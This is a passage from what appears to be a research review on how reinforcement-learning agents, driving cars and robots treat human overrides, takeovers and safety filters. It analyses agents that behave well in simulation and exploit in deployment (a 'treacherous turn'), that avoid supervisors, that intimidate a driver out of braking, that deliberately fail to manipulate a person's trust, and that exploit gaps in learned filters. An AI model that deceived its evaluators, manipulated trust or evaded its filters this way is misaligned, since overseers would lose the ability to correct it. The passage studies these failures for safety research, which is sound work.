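Empirical Sarsa's result shows how much it matters to ignore the present override. It learns that Real leads to poor results but never that its own behaviour in Sim is the reason, because the supervisor steps in at a different state from the one where it would have to change its action. So it avoids the supervisor instead of satisfying it. The evolution strategy finds the connection because it scores whole policies. Behaving well in Sim lowers its average score by only 0.1 points, because it gives up a 1-point exploit in the tenth of episodes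 that land there.

Deception gives a higher return than honesty only if it is fairly reliable. An agent that heads for Real, exploits there and slips up in the simulation with probability p has a return of 2.7 − 5.3p, which falls below the honest policy's return once p exceeds about 17 per cent.

### When a low score is worth having

Langlois and Everitt describe Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa as arguably the best agents in this task, although they earn the least reward. The evolution strategy's policy is a simple form of what Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well while it is weak or under test so that people will trust it with more. Its good behavior in Sim hides the flaw in the reward function. Q-learning exploits the flaw openly, so the supervisor repeatedly stops it and the designers learn that their reward function needs fixing.

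That is a good argument for a development lab, where someone reads the logs and can change the reward. But it assumes, as Langlois and Everitt state, that the flaw exists in the simulation as well as in reality. Suppose the simulator didn't reproduce the flaw, so that exploiting earned a reward of −1 in Sim. Q-learning would then complete the task in Sim, pass the check and exploit the flaw in Real, with the same return of 2.7 as the evolution strategy. The supervisor would be no better off, even though Q-learning wouldn't be deceiving anyone.

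Q-learning doesn't behave well in Real either. All four learners exploit the flaw there when they get the chance, so if the supervisor leaves, Q-learning starts exploiting it at once and earns 2.8. Its openness helps only while someone is checking and acts on the results.

Developers can also undo the benefit when they choose between agents. A team that tries several algorithms and keeps whichever scores highest under supervision is itself maximising reward, so it would discard the agent that scores −2.6 and keep the one that scores 2.7. To benefit from the low-scoring agent, the team has to treat the low score as information about the reward function, not as a reason to change the algorithm.

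In many cases the reward has no flaw. In the whisky world, for example, it measures exactly what the designers want, and an agent that drinks the whisky is just performing the task badly.

### Recording an override as part of the environment

For the whisky, Langlois and Everitt suggest the remedy that Shani and colleagues used for exploration, which is to record the chosen action. If the agent chooses "right" after drinking and staggers left, the record then shows that "right" led to the square on the left. Let K(b | s, a) be the probability that choosing a in state s leads to b. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP in which the next state has probability

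P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b K(b | s, a) P(s′ | s, b),

and the rewards average in the same way. Q-learning finds the best policy for this new problem, so it walks round the flask. It also does better than Empirical Sarsa in one respect, because the new values include the present override as well as later ones. At the guarded door, it would learn that choosing "go through" mostly means waiting.

The designer can choose which action to record for each kind of override. A robot might have a stop button and a worn motor that slips. If its software records the chosen action when the motor slips and the executed action when someone presses the button, Q-learning will account for the worn motor and ignore the button. The software must be able to identify the cause of each override when it happens, which is easy for a button and may be hard for a fault.

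For any single override, though, the designer must choose whether the agent plans for it or ignores it. If the robot's software recorded the chosen action for the stop button too, the robot would learn which jobs people tend to stop, but also that it does better with the button broken. In the off-switch experiment, Rainbow likewise left the button alone only after the experimenters made it learn from the executed action. The remedy lets a designer make this choice separately for each override, but it doesn't produce an agent that plans for a shutdown and still has no reason to prevent it.

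The remedy also fails if the override depends on how the agent would behave in another state, as in Simulation-Oversight. If Q-learning recorded its chosen actions there, it would learn that every action in Real tends to end in an abort. It would then switch to Sim and earn 0.6, as Empirical Sarsa does, without learning why the supervisor keeps intervening.

Even an override based only on the current state can make the method fail. The device with the three levers responds to the agent's probabilities of picking each lever, not to which one it picks on a given try. Under any fixed policy, all three entries in a table of picks would approach the same average, so the agent couldn't use them to learn which lever to favour.

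### Random moves that a designer wants to keep

In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) also sort overrides into two kinds, but through the update rule. Their agent never stops making some random moves, and its value estimates average over those moves. The estimates leave out interruptions by the operator, as in Safe Sarsa, so the agent plans for its own random moves but not for being interrupted.

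Keeping the randomness helps protect the agent from an adversary who interferes with what it perceives. One example is a self-driving car that takes its traffic reports from the radio. Someone who broadcasts false reports could steer a perfectly predictable car down a forest road and into an ambush. If the car sometimes takes another route at random, the ambush is much harder to plan.

The formal example has three states, x, y and z. From y, the agent can go to x or z. The right action earns 15 points in x and 16 in z, and returns the agent to y. A wrong action loses 1 point in x and 30 in z, and leaves the agent where it is. An operator can interrupt the agent only in y. An agent that never makes random moves should always go to z.

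If the adversary makes z look like y, the agent keeps taking the action that is right in y but wrong in z. It loses 30 points a step forever, and nobody can interrupt it in z. But if 5 per cent of its moves are random, split evenly between the two actions, it takes the other action one time in 40. On average, it takes about 40 steps and loses well over 1,000 points before it gets back to y, where the operator can stop it.

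When there is no adversary, those random moves have no benefit, and the occasional wrong actions in z reduce the average payoff of a visit from 16 to about 15.2. Åslund and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the probability of following the optimal policy and the probability of escaping a trap. They say they "show" the trade-off, but they support it with this example and their definition of resilience. Their theorems prove other results, mainly that the learner converges and that an operator can interrupt it safely.

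In this example, ignoring random moves can also lower the agent's score. Once more than about 7 per cent of moves are random, the danger in z outweighs the extra point and the agent should go to x instead. Åslund and colleagues' learner makes that switch because its estimates include the random moves. Standard Q-learning still goes to z, and with 20 per cent of moves random it gets about 12.7 points per visit instead of the 14.9 it would have got in x.

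## Cars and household robots that people take over

In most of the examples so far, an override depended on where the agent was. People who supervise cars and household robots react instead to what the machine does, so the machine can change how often they step in, for example by doing the job better or by resisting them.

In an invented example, a person in a self-driving car brakes whenever it goes fast, unless another vehicle is so close behind that braking might cause a collision. The trip takes 20 minutes if the car goes fast and the person brakes, 16 minutes if it goes at a moderate speed and the person doesn't brake, and 12 minutes if it goes fast and a vehicle close behind keeps the person from braking. The car's reward depends only on the length of the trip.

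| Who chooses | Choice | Expected trip | Actual trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override-ignoring car | Go fast | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Car that plans for the braking | Go fast with a vehicle close behind | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Designer | Moderate speed | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |

The competence cost of ignoring the driver is 8 minutes. The car can recover 4 of those minutes through anticipation, by driving at a speed the driver accepts. Recovering the other 4 would require resistance, in which the car makes the driver afraid to brake.

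Counting overrides doesn't distinguish the 16-minute trip from the 12-minute one, because the driver never brakes on either. A penalty for every use of the brake would make the 20-minute trip look worse and leave the 12-minute trip the best. The designer would have to anticipate the trick and add a penalty of more than 4 minutes for having a vehicle close behind.

### Two cars on a narrow road

The example simplifies a story that El Mhamdi and colleagues use to introduce interruptions among several learners. Two self-driving cars share a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob behind. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses a little for getting too close to the vehicle ahead. Without interruptions, both learn to drive fast with a large gap between them. But Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't do this when Bob's car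 is so close that Adam fears a collision.

Bob never interrupts his own car. It learns to follow Adam's car closely, because the higher speed gains it more than the small gap loses it. Then snow falls and Adam needs to slow down. His brake still works, but he is afraid to use it because slowing down isn't safe with Bob's car so close behind. With the times from the example above, following closely saves Bob's car 8 minutes, so the penalty for a small gap would have to be worth more than 8 minutes to make the car leave a larger one.

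Making each car safely interruptible on its own doesn't prevent this. That protection keeps a car's own interruptions from affecting what it learns, but Bob's car isn't being interrupted. To Bob's car, Adam's braking is part of the traffic. Even a Q-learning car, whose learning would not be affected by Bob's own braking, would learn from Adam's.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove the point with a small game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get a point if their choices match. Interrupting the first agent forces it to choose 0, and interrupting the second forces it to choose 1. Suppose the second agent has come to prefer 0 but picks at random 10 per cent of the time. When the first agent chooses 0, it gets a point 95 per cent of the time. If interruptions force the second agent to choose 1 on nine steps out of ten, that falls to 9.5 per cent. The first agent sees only its own choice and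 reward, so interruptions of its partner change the value it learns for 0.

The original definition of safe interruptibility compares an agent with the best possible policy, and no policy is simply best while the other agents are still learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replace it with *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which has two conditions. The agents must keep trying every combination of actions in every state. And once the agents' tables Q_t, the state s and the action a are given, the probability θ of obeying an interruption must make no difference to the next update:

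P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s, a, θ) = P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s, a).

Q-learning satisfies the second condition if each agent sees what all the others do and keeps a separate value for every combination of actions. With ten cars and five actions each, every car would need almost 10 million values for each state. Interruptions can also still affect how a car uses these values. If Bob's car chooses its own action by predicting what Adam's car will do next, and it learned to predict this while Adam kept braking, the interruptions affect its behaviour again.

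For agents that see only their own actions, the remedy is to delete every step on which anyone interrupted any agent. Bob's car then learns only from steps on which Adam left the brake alone, and on those steps it gains nothing by closing the gap. This requires a signal at each step that tells every agent whether an interruption happened anywhere in the system. On a real road, Adam's car would have to tell Bob's car whether a person or the software had braked. The agents must also keep exploring despite the interruptions. An interruption may depend on the situation and the chosen actions, but not on how the step turns out. Otherwise deleting steps biases the data, as it did with the supervisor who interrupted whenever a bad outcome began.

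With this remedy, Bob's car ignores Adam's brake just as a safely interruptible car ignores its own brake. It keeps its distance, as the designers want, but it also keeps planning for a speed that Adam won't allow, which puts it back at the 20 minutes in the earlier example.

### What a car can learn from a takeover

El Mhamdi and colleagues treat interruptions as a disturbance to remove from the data, but most researchers who train cars under supervision treat them as information. When a person takes the wheel, it shows that the car chose a bad action, and the person's action, which is executed instead, shows a better one.

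*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) tested an influential method of this kind, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), in a driving simulator called MetaDrive. The car received no reward for driving well. A person watched it with both hands on a steering wheel and took over by pressing a paddle. HACO stored the person's action and the car's, and trained the car to assign a higher value to the person's. It also penalised the car for the first step of each takeover by 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two actions, so the penalty was close to zero if the car was already doing roughly what the person then did.

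Training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for about 8,300 of those steps. The car then reached its destination without human help in 83 per cent of trips through new scenes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that did receive the reward reached 82 per cent after a million steps.

HACO's training involved about 30 collisions, compared with about 2,800 for the standard algorithm, mostly because HACO trained for fewer steps. HACO had about 1 collision per thousand steps, compared with 2.8 for the standard algorithm. Once the person had left, the HACO car was no safer than the standard algorithm's car, with 0.79 collisions per trip against 0.73.

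The takeover penalty was essential. Without it, the car drove straight at the edge of the road, and it never reached its destination when driving alone. Li and colleagues explain that the learned values described the car and the person driving together, so the car could do well by forcing the person to take over. With a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, the car stayed where it started, like the lunar lander that avoided its supervisor by never landing. A flat penalty can punish the car for correcting a mistake, because people react late and may take over when the correction has already begun. Each of these two variants was run only once, but the results were extreme.

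Even the successful HACO car learned from its supervisor to drive slowly and give way often, because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down.

All three HACO researchers also worked on its successor, proxy value propagation (PVP), which Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe. PVP has no separate takeover penalty. It pushes the entries in the table of action values, or the neural network that replaces it, towards these targets:

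Person's action during a takeover: Q(s, a) → 1

Car's rejected action: Q(s, a) → −1

Every recorded step: Q(s, a) → γ max_b Q(s′, b)

The third line is the Q-learning update without a reward. It spreads the labels to states where nobody intervened, and removing it cut the success rate from 86 to 22 per cent.

The car can't simply be given a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for its own rejected ones, because a reward-based update needs to know the next state, and a rejected action never happened, so it has none. When Peng and colleagues used only the +1 reward, the car learned to misbehave so that the person would always be in control. With γ = 0.99, the rewards would add up to 100 if the person drove forever, whereas a value of 1 can't add up in this way.

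*Predictive preference learning* (PPL) lets the car learn more from each takeover. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, show the supervisor where the car will be over the next second if it carries on as it is. If the supervisor then takes over, PPL assumes that the supervisor's action would also be better than the car's in the next four predicted states, and trains the car to prefer it there. Looking further ahead made the results worse, because an action that is correct at the takeover may be wrong a second later.

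The table compares these methods with two older ones that only imitate the supervisor, HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression (IWR). The collision figures and the first column of success rates come from Peng and colleagues, whose cars trained for 40,000 to 51,000 steps. The last column comes from Cai and colleagues, who stopped training after 10,000 steps. Success means reaching the destination with no person involved.

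| Method | What it does with a takeover | Collisions in training | Success, long training | Success, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates the person's action | 56 | 4.5% | not tested |
| IWR | Imitates it, with extra weight on takeovers | 52 | 46.5% | 23% |
| HACO | Compares both actions and penalises the start of a takeover | 130 | 13.9% | 11% |
| PVP | Sets the values of both actions | 77 | 85.7% | 46% |
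| PPL | Compares both actions, in predicted states too | not tested | not tested | 76% |

HACO's success rate was 83 per cent in its own paper but 14 per cent in Peng and colleagues' comparison, which used the same simulator and involved the same researchers. Peng and colleagues used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, and ran most of the human-supervised methods only once or a few times. Small differences in who supervises, and with what controls, may matter as much as the algorithm.

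The clearest evidence that a car should learn from both its supervisor's actions and its own rejected ones comes from Cai and colleagues' tests with a simulated supervisor, which avoid the variation in human supervision. Full PPL succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Its success rate fell to 36 per cent when they dropped the rejected actions, and to 45 per cent when they kept those but replaced the supervisor's actions with random ones.

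Some methods use less of the information in a takeover. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so it doesn't have to assume that the person's correction was good. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, combined PVP with another learning algorithm and trained a real ground vehicle directly on the road.

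### Takeovers that end and takeovers that continue

People took over the cars above to help train them, and all the success rates come from cars driving alone, so none of those rates measures a competence cost. In that setting, the serious error is to rely on takeovers, as the car that headed for the edge of the road did.

People still take over from the cars they already own. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, whose drivers or safety testers have to step in when necessary. Each vehicle saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after every takeover.

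These records are messier than those from an attentive supervisor in a simulator. Drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan was fine, and they often take over too late, so a car that copies them learns to react late. Ren and colleagues therefore made new versions of each correction that began between half a second and 2.5 seconds earlier, and added variations on the car's own plans. They trained a second network to score these candidates, using normal driving to teach it what a good path looks like and takeovers to teach it to mark down paths that led to one within six seconds. In about a third of the training examples from the six seconds before a takeover, a candidate scored clearly higher than what had actually happened, and the car trained on that candidate instead.

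They tested the result in 587 difficult scenes, reconstructed from other takeover records. The original car got through 70.9 per cent of them. Copying the recorded driving raised this to 75.3 per cent, and the full method raised it to 81.6 per cent. When the experimenters replaced the recorded path wherever any candidate scored higher, the success rate was about 2 percentage points lower than with the selective method. A takeover is evidence of a mistake, but not that everything before it was wrong.

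These tests had no driver, unlike the cars on the road, so they measured only how well the updated car avoids collisions by itself. They didn't measure whether drivers now take over less often, or how well the car and its driver do together, which is what matters while a driver has to stay at the wheel. For such a car, planning around a predictable takeover can be sensible, and ignoring it leads to worse results, such as the 20-minute trip.

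Continuing takeovers also make it more dangerous to treat the absence of a takeover as a sign of approval, as Peng and colleagues do. Ren and colleagues similarly use driving that led to no takeover as a good example. But Adam also leaves the brake alone when he is too frightened to use it. In records of his trips, he would appear to object to fast driving when the road behind him is empty and accept it when Bob's car is close behind him. A car could learn from those records that driving fast is better with Bob close behind, even if nobody ever rewarded it for avoiding takeovers. None of these experiments tests whether this happens.

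### A robot that plans for trust

A robot can also predict takeovers. In Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, a person can let it continue or step in and move the object instead. The team gets 1 point for each bottle the robot moves, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if the robot breaks the glass, but loses nothing for a dropped bottle. If the person steps in, the team gets 0 points for that object.

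In these experiments the robot never dropped anything, but the participants didn't know that it wouldn't. Many stopped it from touching the glass, and the team lost 3 points each time they did.

Chen and colleagues represent the person's trust as a number from 1 to 7 that the robot can't observe. The robot keeps a probability for each level and updates it after every step, based on whether the person stepped in and how the attempt went. The researchers first asked 76 people online to rate their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and stayed level or fell slightly when the person stepped in. People who trusted the robot more stepped in less, especially for the glass.

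The robot with the trust model cleared the bottles first and left the glass until last, while the comparison robot, which didn't model trust, started with the glass. In an online experiment, 201 participants responded to videos of the robots. They intervened 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less often on the glass when the robot modelled trust. In an experiment with a real arm and 20 participants, the reductions were 100 and 71 per cent. The robot with the trust model earned significantly higher total reward in both experiments, although the second had only ten people in each group.

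The comparison robot took overrides into account, expecting people to step in at a fixed rate for each kind of object. On that assumption, the order of the objects hardly matters. If nobody ever stepped in, starting with the glass would be worth about 0.1 points more than finishing with it, out of a total of 8, because of discounting. The robot with the trust model had a better reason to choose an order, since it predicted that four successes would make the person less likely to stop the fifth attempt. Its advantage therefore depends on the person's attitude changing during the task, which the robot planned for.

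Average trust developed similarly with both robots, since both kept succeeding. The robot with the trust model did better partly because it attempted the glass after trust had risen, while the other robot attempted it before.

Clearing bottles properly is part of the job, and the trust it produced was accurate because this robot could carry the glass. By that standard, the robot was doing its task acceptably, not resisting takeover. But its objective was the team's total reward, which did not require the trust to be deserved. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes a later planner in which trust also affects whether people take over, and the robot's performance also affects trust.

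In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a longer version of the study, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) simulated a robot that would break the glass nine times out of ten. They also allowed it to fail on purpose and lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The robot reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would be worried enough to take over when it reached for the glass.

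Letting this robot try the glass is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, compared with 0 if the person steps in. Failing with three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the person steps in on the glass by more than about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the chance would have to rise by more than about 38 percentage points.

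This robot makes an override more likely, which benefits the person because the glass survives, but it does so by misleading the person about how well it handles bottles. The planner will influence trust in whichever direction earns more points. If the designer had forgotten the penalty for breaking the glass, an attempt would be worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points, slightly more than the 0 for an intervention. The same planner could then score more by clearing the bottles carefully until the person trusted it, and then picking up a glass that it would almost certainly break.

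## Robots whose unsafe commands are replaced automatically

In many robots, a program called a *safety filter*, or shield, takes the supervisor's place. It checks each command before the robot carries it out and replaces the unsafe ones. Unlike Adam with his brake, it can act many times a second, and without his fear of the car behind.

A filter has to account for more than the next moment. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can save it. Filters therefore use a set of safe states, from which the robot can always avoid failure if it is given the right commands. A command is safe if every state it could lead to is also in the set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls a filter perfect if it uses the largest possible set of this kind, always outputs a safe command and leaves every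 safe command unchanged. Real filters only approximate this, for example by simulating the robot a short time ahead or by using a neural network to estimate how close it is to failure.

### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 47 works on filters with hard guarantees and sorted them by how they deal with unsafe commands. *Replacement* substitutes a safe command, chosen at random or by a backup controller, that need not resemble the original. *Projection* substitutes the safe command closest to the original. *Masking* removes unsafe commands beforehand, so the robot can only choose a safe one.

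The way a filter replaces unsafe commands affects how much a robot loses by ignoring the filter. Suppose a delivery cart can command any speed from 0 to 10 metres per minute, and the filter allows at most 6. A cart that ignores the filter commands 10. If the filter replaces that with a full stop, the cart goes nowhere. If it substitutes a random safe speed, the cart averages 3. If it uses projection, which substitutes the nearest safe speed, the cart moves at 6, the best it could do under the filter.

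But projection corrects the cart's commands without correcting its plan. Suppose the cart can take a clear 60-metre route or a cluttered 35-metre one where it can't exceed 5 metres per minute. At 10 metres per minute, the clear route would take 6 minutes and the cluttered one would take 7, so a cart that ignores the filter when planning takes the clear route. The filter then limits it to 6 metres per minute, and the trip takes 10 minutes. The competence cost is the 3 minutes it would have saved on the cluttered route, even though the filter changed each command as little as possible.

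Masking avoids this mistake if the designer also applies the mask inside the learning rule. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning that takes the maximum over only the safe next actions. The cart would then value the clear route at a speed of 6 and choose the cluttered one.

### What the robot records

When a filter changes a robot's command by replacement or projection, the designer has to decide what to record. Krasowski and colleagues list four options. The last column shows how each affects a learner such as Q-learning.

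| Recorded command | Recorded reward | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own | What the executed command earned | Anticipates the filter |
| The robot's own | The same, minus a penalty for the correction | Anticipates the filter and prefers not to trigger it |
| The executed one | What it earned | Ignores the filter |
| Both, as separate entries | Penalty on the robot's own command only | Anticipates the filter, because blocked commands get low values |

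Recording the robot's own command makes the filter part of the environment, as in the whisky example. This works well for most filters, because they respond only to the current state and command.

Recording the executed command is less straightforward here than it was for the off switch, because a good filter never lets an unsafe command through. The cart would have no data on speeds above 6. If its neural network learned at low speeds that faster is better and extrapolated from that, the cart would plan for a speed of 10, which it had never reached. So the robot ignores the filter, but it has to partly guess what unsafe commands would do without it.

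Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on two simulated balancing tasks, an upside-down pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms, each trained ten times per setting. On the drone, recording the robot's own command with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection. Replacement with random safe commands did better on average than projection or masking. One reason may be that projection puts the robot at the edge of what is safe, so a few unsafe commands in a row leave it with hardly any safe options.

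Recording executed commands harmed PPO most, an algorithm that assumes its data come from its own current policy. On the pendulum under projection, a version of PPO with a fixed list of possible commands averaged −0.52 (0 is perfect) when executed commands were recorded, and the filter was still correcting 28 per cent of its commands after training. When the commands PPO chose were recorded instead, it averaged −0.15, with 3 per cent corrected. TD3, an algorithm that can learn from other policies' actions, scored −0.07 with executed commands and needed no corrections. This suggests that PPO did worse at least partly because executed commands violate its assumption about where its data come from.

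These tasks can't show much of a competence cost, because keeping the pendulum balanced also keeps it safe. A robot that ignores the filter will rarely trigger it once it has learned the task. The cost should appear in tasks where the best unfiltered behaviour includes commands that the filter would replace.

### Why a filter need not lower final performance

Engineers have often assumed that a filter limits how good a robot can become. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect one doesn't, if the robot trains with it and keeps it afterwards. Write φ(s, a) for the command that the filter outputs when the robot chooses a in state s. The robot then faces an ordinary MDP with

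next-state probability P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and reward R(s, φ(s, a)).

Any algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary MDPs will therefore find it here too. The rest of the proof compares this policy with the best policy that never does anything unsafe. The filter makes the robot's behaviour safe under any policy, so the robot can't get a higher return than the best safe policy. The best safe policy never issues a command that the filter would change, so its return is the same with the filter on. The highest return in the filtered problem therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy.

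The proof assumes that the robot starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment's rules nor the filter changes over time. The most important assumption is that the filter is perfect. If the cart could safely travel at 8 and the filter still held it to 6, the filter would be changing commands from the best safe policy, and training could not recover the lost speed. The theorem also does not cover robots that take risks, and a robot without a filter may well earn more than any safe policy.

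A policy that is optimal in the filtered problem has no competence cost as defined here. The result doesn't cover a robot that trained without the filter and receives it later, which is the kind that ignores overrides.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to drive to a goal between pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. One of their filters let a command through only after simulating the backup controller bringing the car to a stop. With this filter, the car never hit anything in training and scored at least as high as cars trained by two standard methods without a filter. On the circling task, it also clearly outscored a car whose filter relied on a neural network's estimate of danger, so the choice of filter affected performance as well as safety. Oh and colleagues didn't add a filter to the cars trained without one, so these results don't measure the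 competence cost.

### Drones and four-legged robots that get the filter late

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) did make that comparison in *Safety Filtering While Training*. A simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. It earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the path, for a maximum of 250. The filter enforced limits on position, speed and tilt. The space allowed was 5 per cent smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break the limits.

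The experimenters trained some drones without the filter and others with it. The drones trained with the filter received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction and always started from states that the filter could keep safe. All the drones used PPO and recorded their own commands. The experimenters trained each version five times, tested it from 100 starting points with the filter on, and measured its return with the filter off.

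| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

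The drone in the top row learned to fly as if nothing would correct it, and its return fell by 22 points when the filter was turned on. The best filter-trained drone scored 14 points more under the same filter, which puts the competence cost at about 7 per cent. This estimate is rough because returns varied by about 15 points between runs and starting points, and because the penalty and the safe starts may also have helped the filter-trained drone.

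Part of the loss came from *chattering*, in which a controller keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps correcting it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how sharply the rotor commands changed during a flight, and got 16.4 for the drone in the top row and 7.5 for the best filter-trained drone.

The second row suggests a simpler remedy. That drone trained without the filter but was penalized for breaking the limits that the filter enforces, and this recovered 10 of the 14 points. The pattern was stronger on a real drone flying a flatter figure of eight, where the maximum score was 375 points. It scored 263.5 when trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, 311.7 with a penalty for breaking limits, and 316.1 with the filter. Most of the loss in competence came from not knowing the limits, which a robot can learn without learning how the filter responds.

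In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated four-legged robots played a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tried to reach the other's line, and it lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. One group trained with a learned filter and no extra reward for avoiding the filter's corrections. Four other groups trained without the filter, using standard methods that discourage violations, and then played both with and without it.

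In the symmetric game, the filter-trained robots won 76.5 per cent of their matches, while the robots that got the filter late won between 40.5 and 53.5 per cent. Adding the filter late made robots safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In a second version, where one robot attacked and the other defended, three of the four groups won less often with the late filter than without it, and one group's win rate fell from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain that these robots keep proposing unsafe moves in some situations, so the filter keeps interrupting their play.

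A win rate depends on the opponents, so these gaps aren't strictly competence costs. But they are much larger than the drone's 7 per cent, even though the robots had already learned to avoid violations, so knowing the limits was evidently not enough for them. This is probably because an opponent can keep forcing a robot towards its limits, whereas the drone follows the same path on every flight.

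### Robots that lean on the filter

Training with the filter can also leave a drone performing poorly without it. The drone that scored highest with the filter fell from 214.1 points to 31.2 when the experimenters removed the filter (last column of the drone table).

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse what they call action aliasing, which helps to explain this. Projection turns many unsafe commands into the same safe one. Whether the cart commands 7 or 10, it moves at 6 and earns the same reward, so nothing in the data favours the milder command. The cart can therefore keep commanding 10 without losing any reward until somebody removes the filter.

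Aliasing can also slow learning while the filter is on. Many algorithms improve a command by following the slope of its estimated value, but for unsafe commands that slope is flat in the direction of the correction. Oh and colleagues' proof about the best policy still holds, but the learner may get stuck before finding that policy. Some designers instead build the filter into the policy, so that the learner can calculate how changing its command affects the corrected one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best return. With TD3, however, the built-in version failed to converge in several runs on the harder tasks, because the flat direction then enters every update directly.

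A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the slope in the reward, so that a command of 7 scores better than 10, and 6 scores better than both. In Markgraf and colleagues' tests on four tasks, the penalty usually helped. With one algorithm, it slightly lowered performance in a navigation task where the shortest path runs close to obstacles and a penalised robot keeps farther from them than it needs to.

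The penalty also makes the robot's performance less dependent on the filter. At a penalty weight of 10, the drone scored 210.7 points with or without the filter, only 3.4 points below the best filtered score, although the unfiltered returns varied widely, by about 50 points. The drones still needed the filter for safety, since every one broke some limits without it.

Which training method is better depends on how reliably the filter will be present. When the filter works, the best filter-trained drone scores 3.8 points more than the drone trained without a filter but penalised for breaking limits. When the filter is missing, it scores 191 points less. The penalty-trained drone therefore has the higher average return if the filter is missing on more than about 2 per cent of flights. However, it broke its limits on 67 per cent of its training steps, compared with 0.22 per cent for the filter-trained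 drone. These violations are harmless in a simulator but could rule the method out on real hardware.

Some engineers want to remove the filter after training, because humanoid robots have noisy sensors and little spare computing power. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained robots with both a filter and an extra reward for choosing safe commands. A real humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter, whereas robots trained with the filter alone did much worse once it was removed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter even after training with penalties, because removing it also removes the safety guarantee. Success on the stairs doesn't resolve that objection, since a guarantee is meant to cover untested cases.

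### What a robot could gain by getting past its filter

A robot that anticipates its filter might also learn to resist it, but it would gain little by resisting the kind of filter that Oh and colleagues assume. That filter is a fixed function of the state and the command, so the robot can't change how it responds to a given command in a given state. The robot can have fewer commands corrected only by issuing safer ones, which is an acceptable way to do the task. This holds only if the robot can't disable the filter. If some sequence of permitted commands could do so, the robot would have a reason to issue them, because an unsafe policy could earn more reward.

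A learned filter mistakenly lets some unsafe commands through. If one of those commands earns more reward than the safe alternatives, ordinary reward-seeking will lead the robot to favour it and to drift towards situations in which the filter fails. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter in this way. Penalising the robot for corrections can add to the incentive, because the robot also avoids the penalty when the filter mistakes an unsafe command for a safe one.

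A robot that ignores overrides has no reason to look for gaps in the filter, but it keeps issuing unsafe commands, so whenever the filter fails, one of them is likely to get through.

In *FAITH* (2026), a robot's filter and its task policy learn at the same time. The task reward contains no safety term, and the policy adapts to the filter's corrections. This keeps the two goals from competing within one policy, but it means that only the filter discourages unsafe shortcuts. The filter's training data include old unsafe and near-unsafe moments so that it stays accurate on them as the policy changes. In the touchdown game, robots with the learned filter still committed a violation in about one game in ten. The game's rules add another safeguard, because a robot that falls over loses the match and so gains nothing if the filter fails to prevent a fall.

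## Interruptions known in advance: nightly shutdowns, time limits and language-model agents

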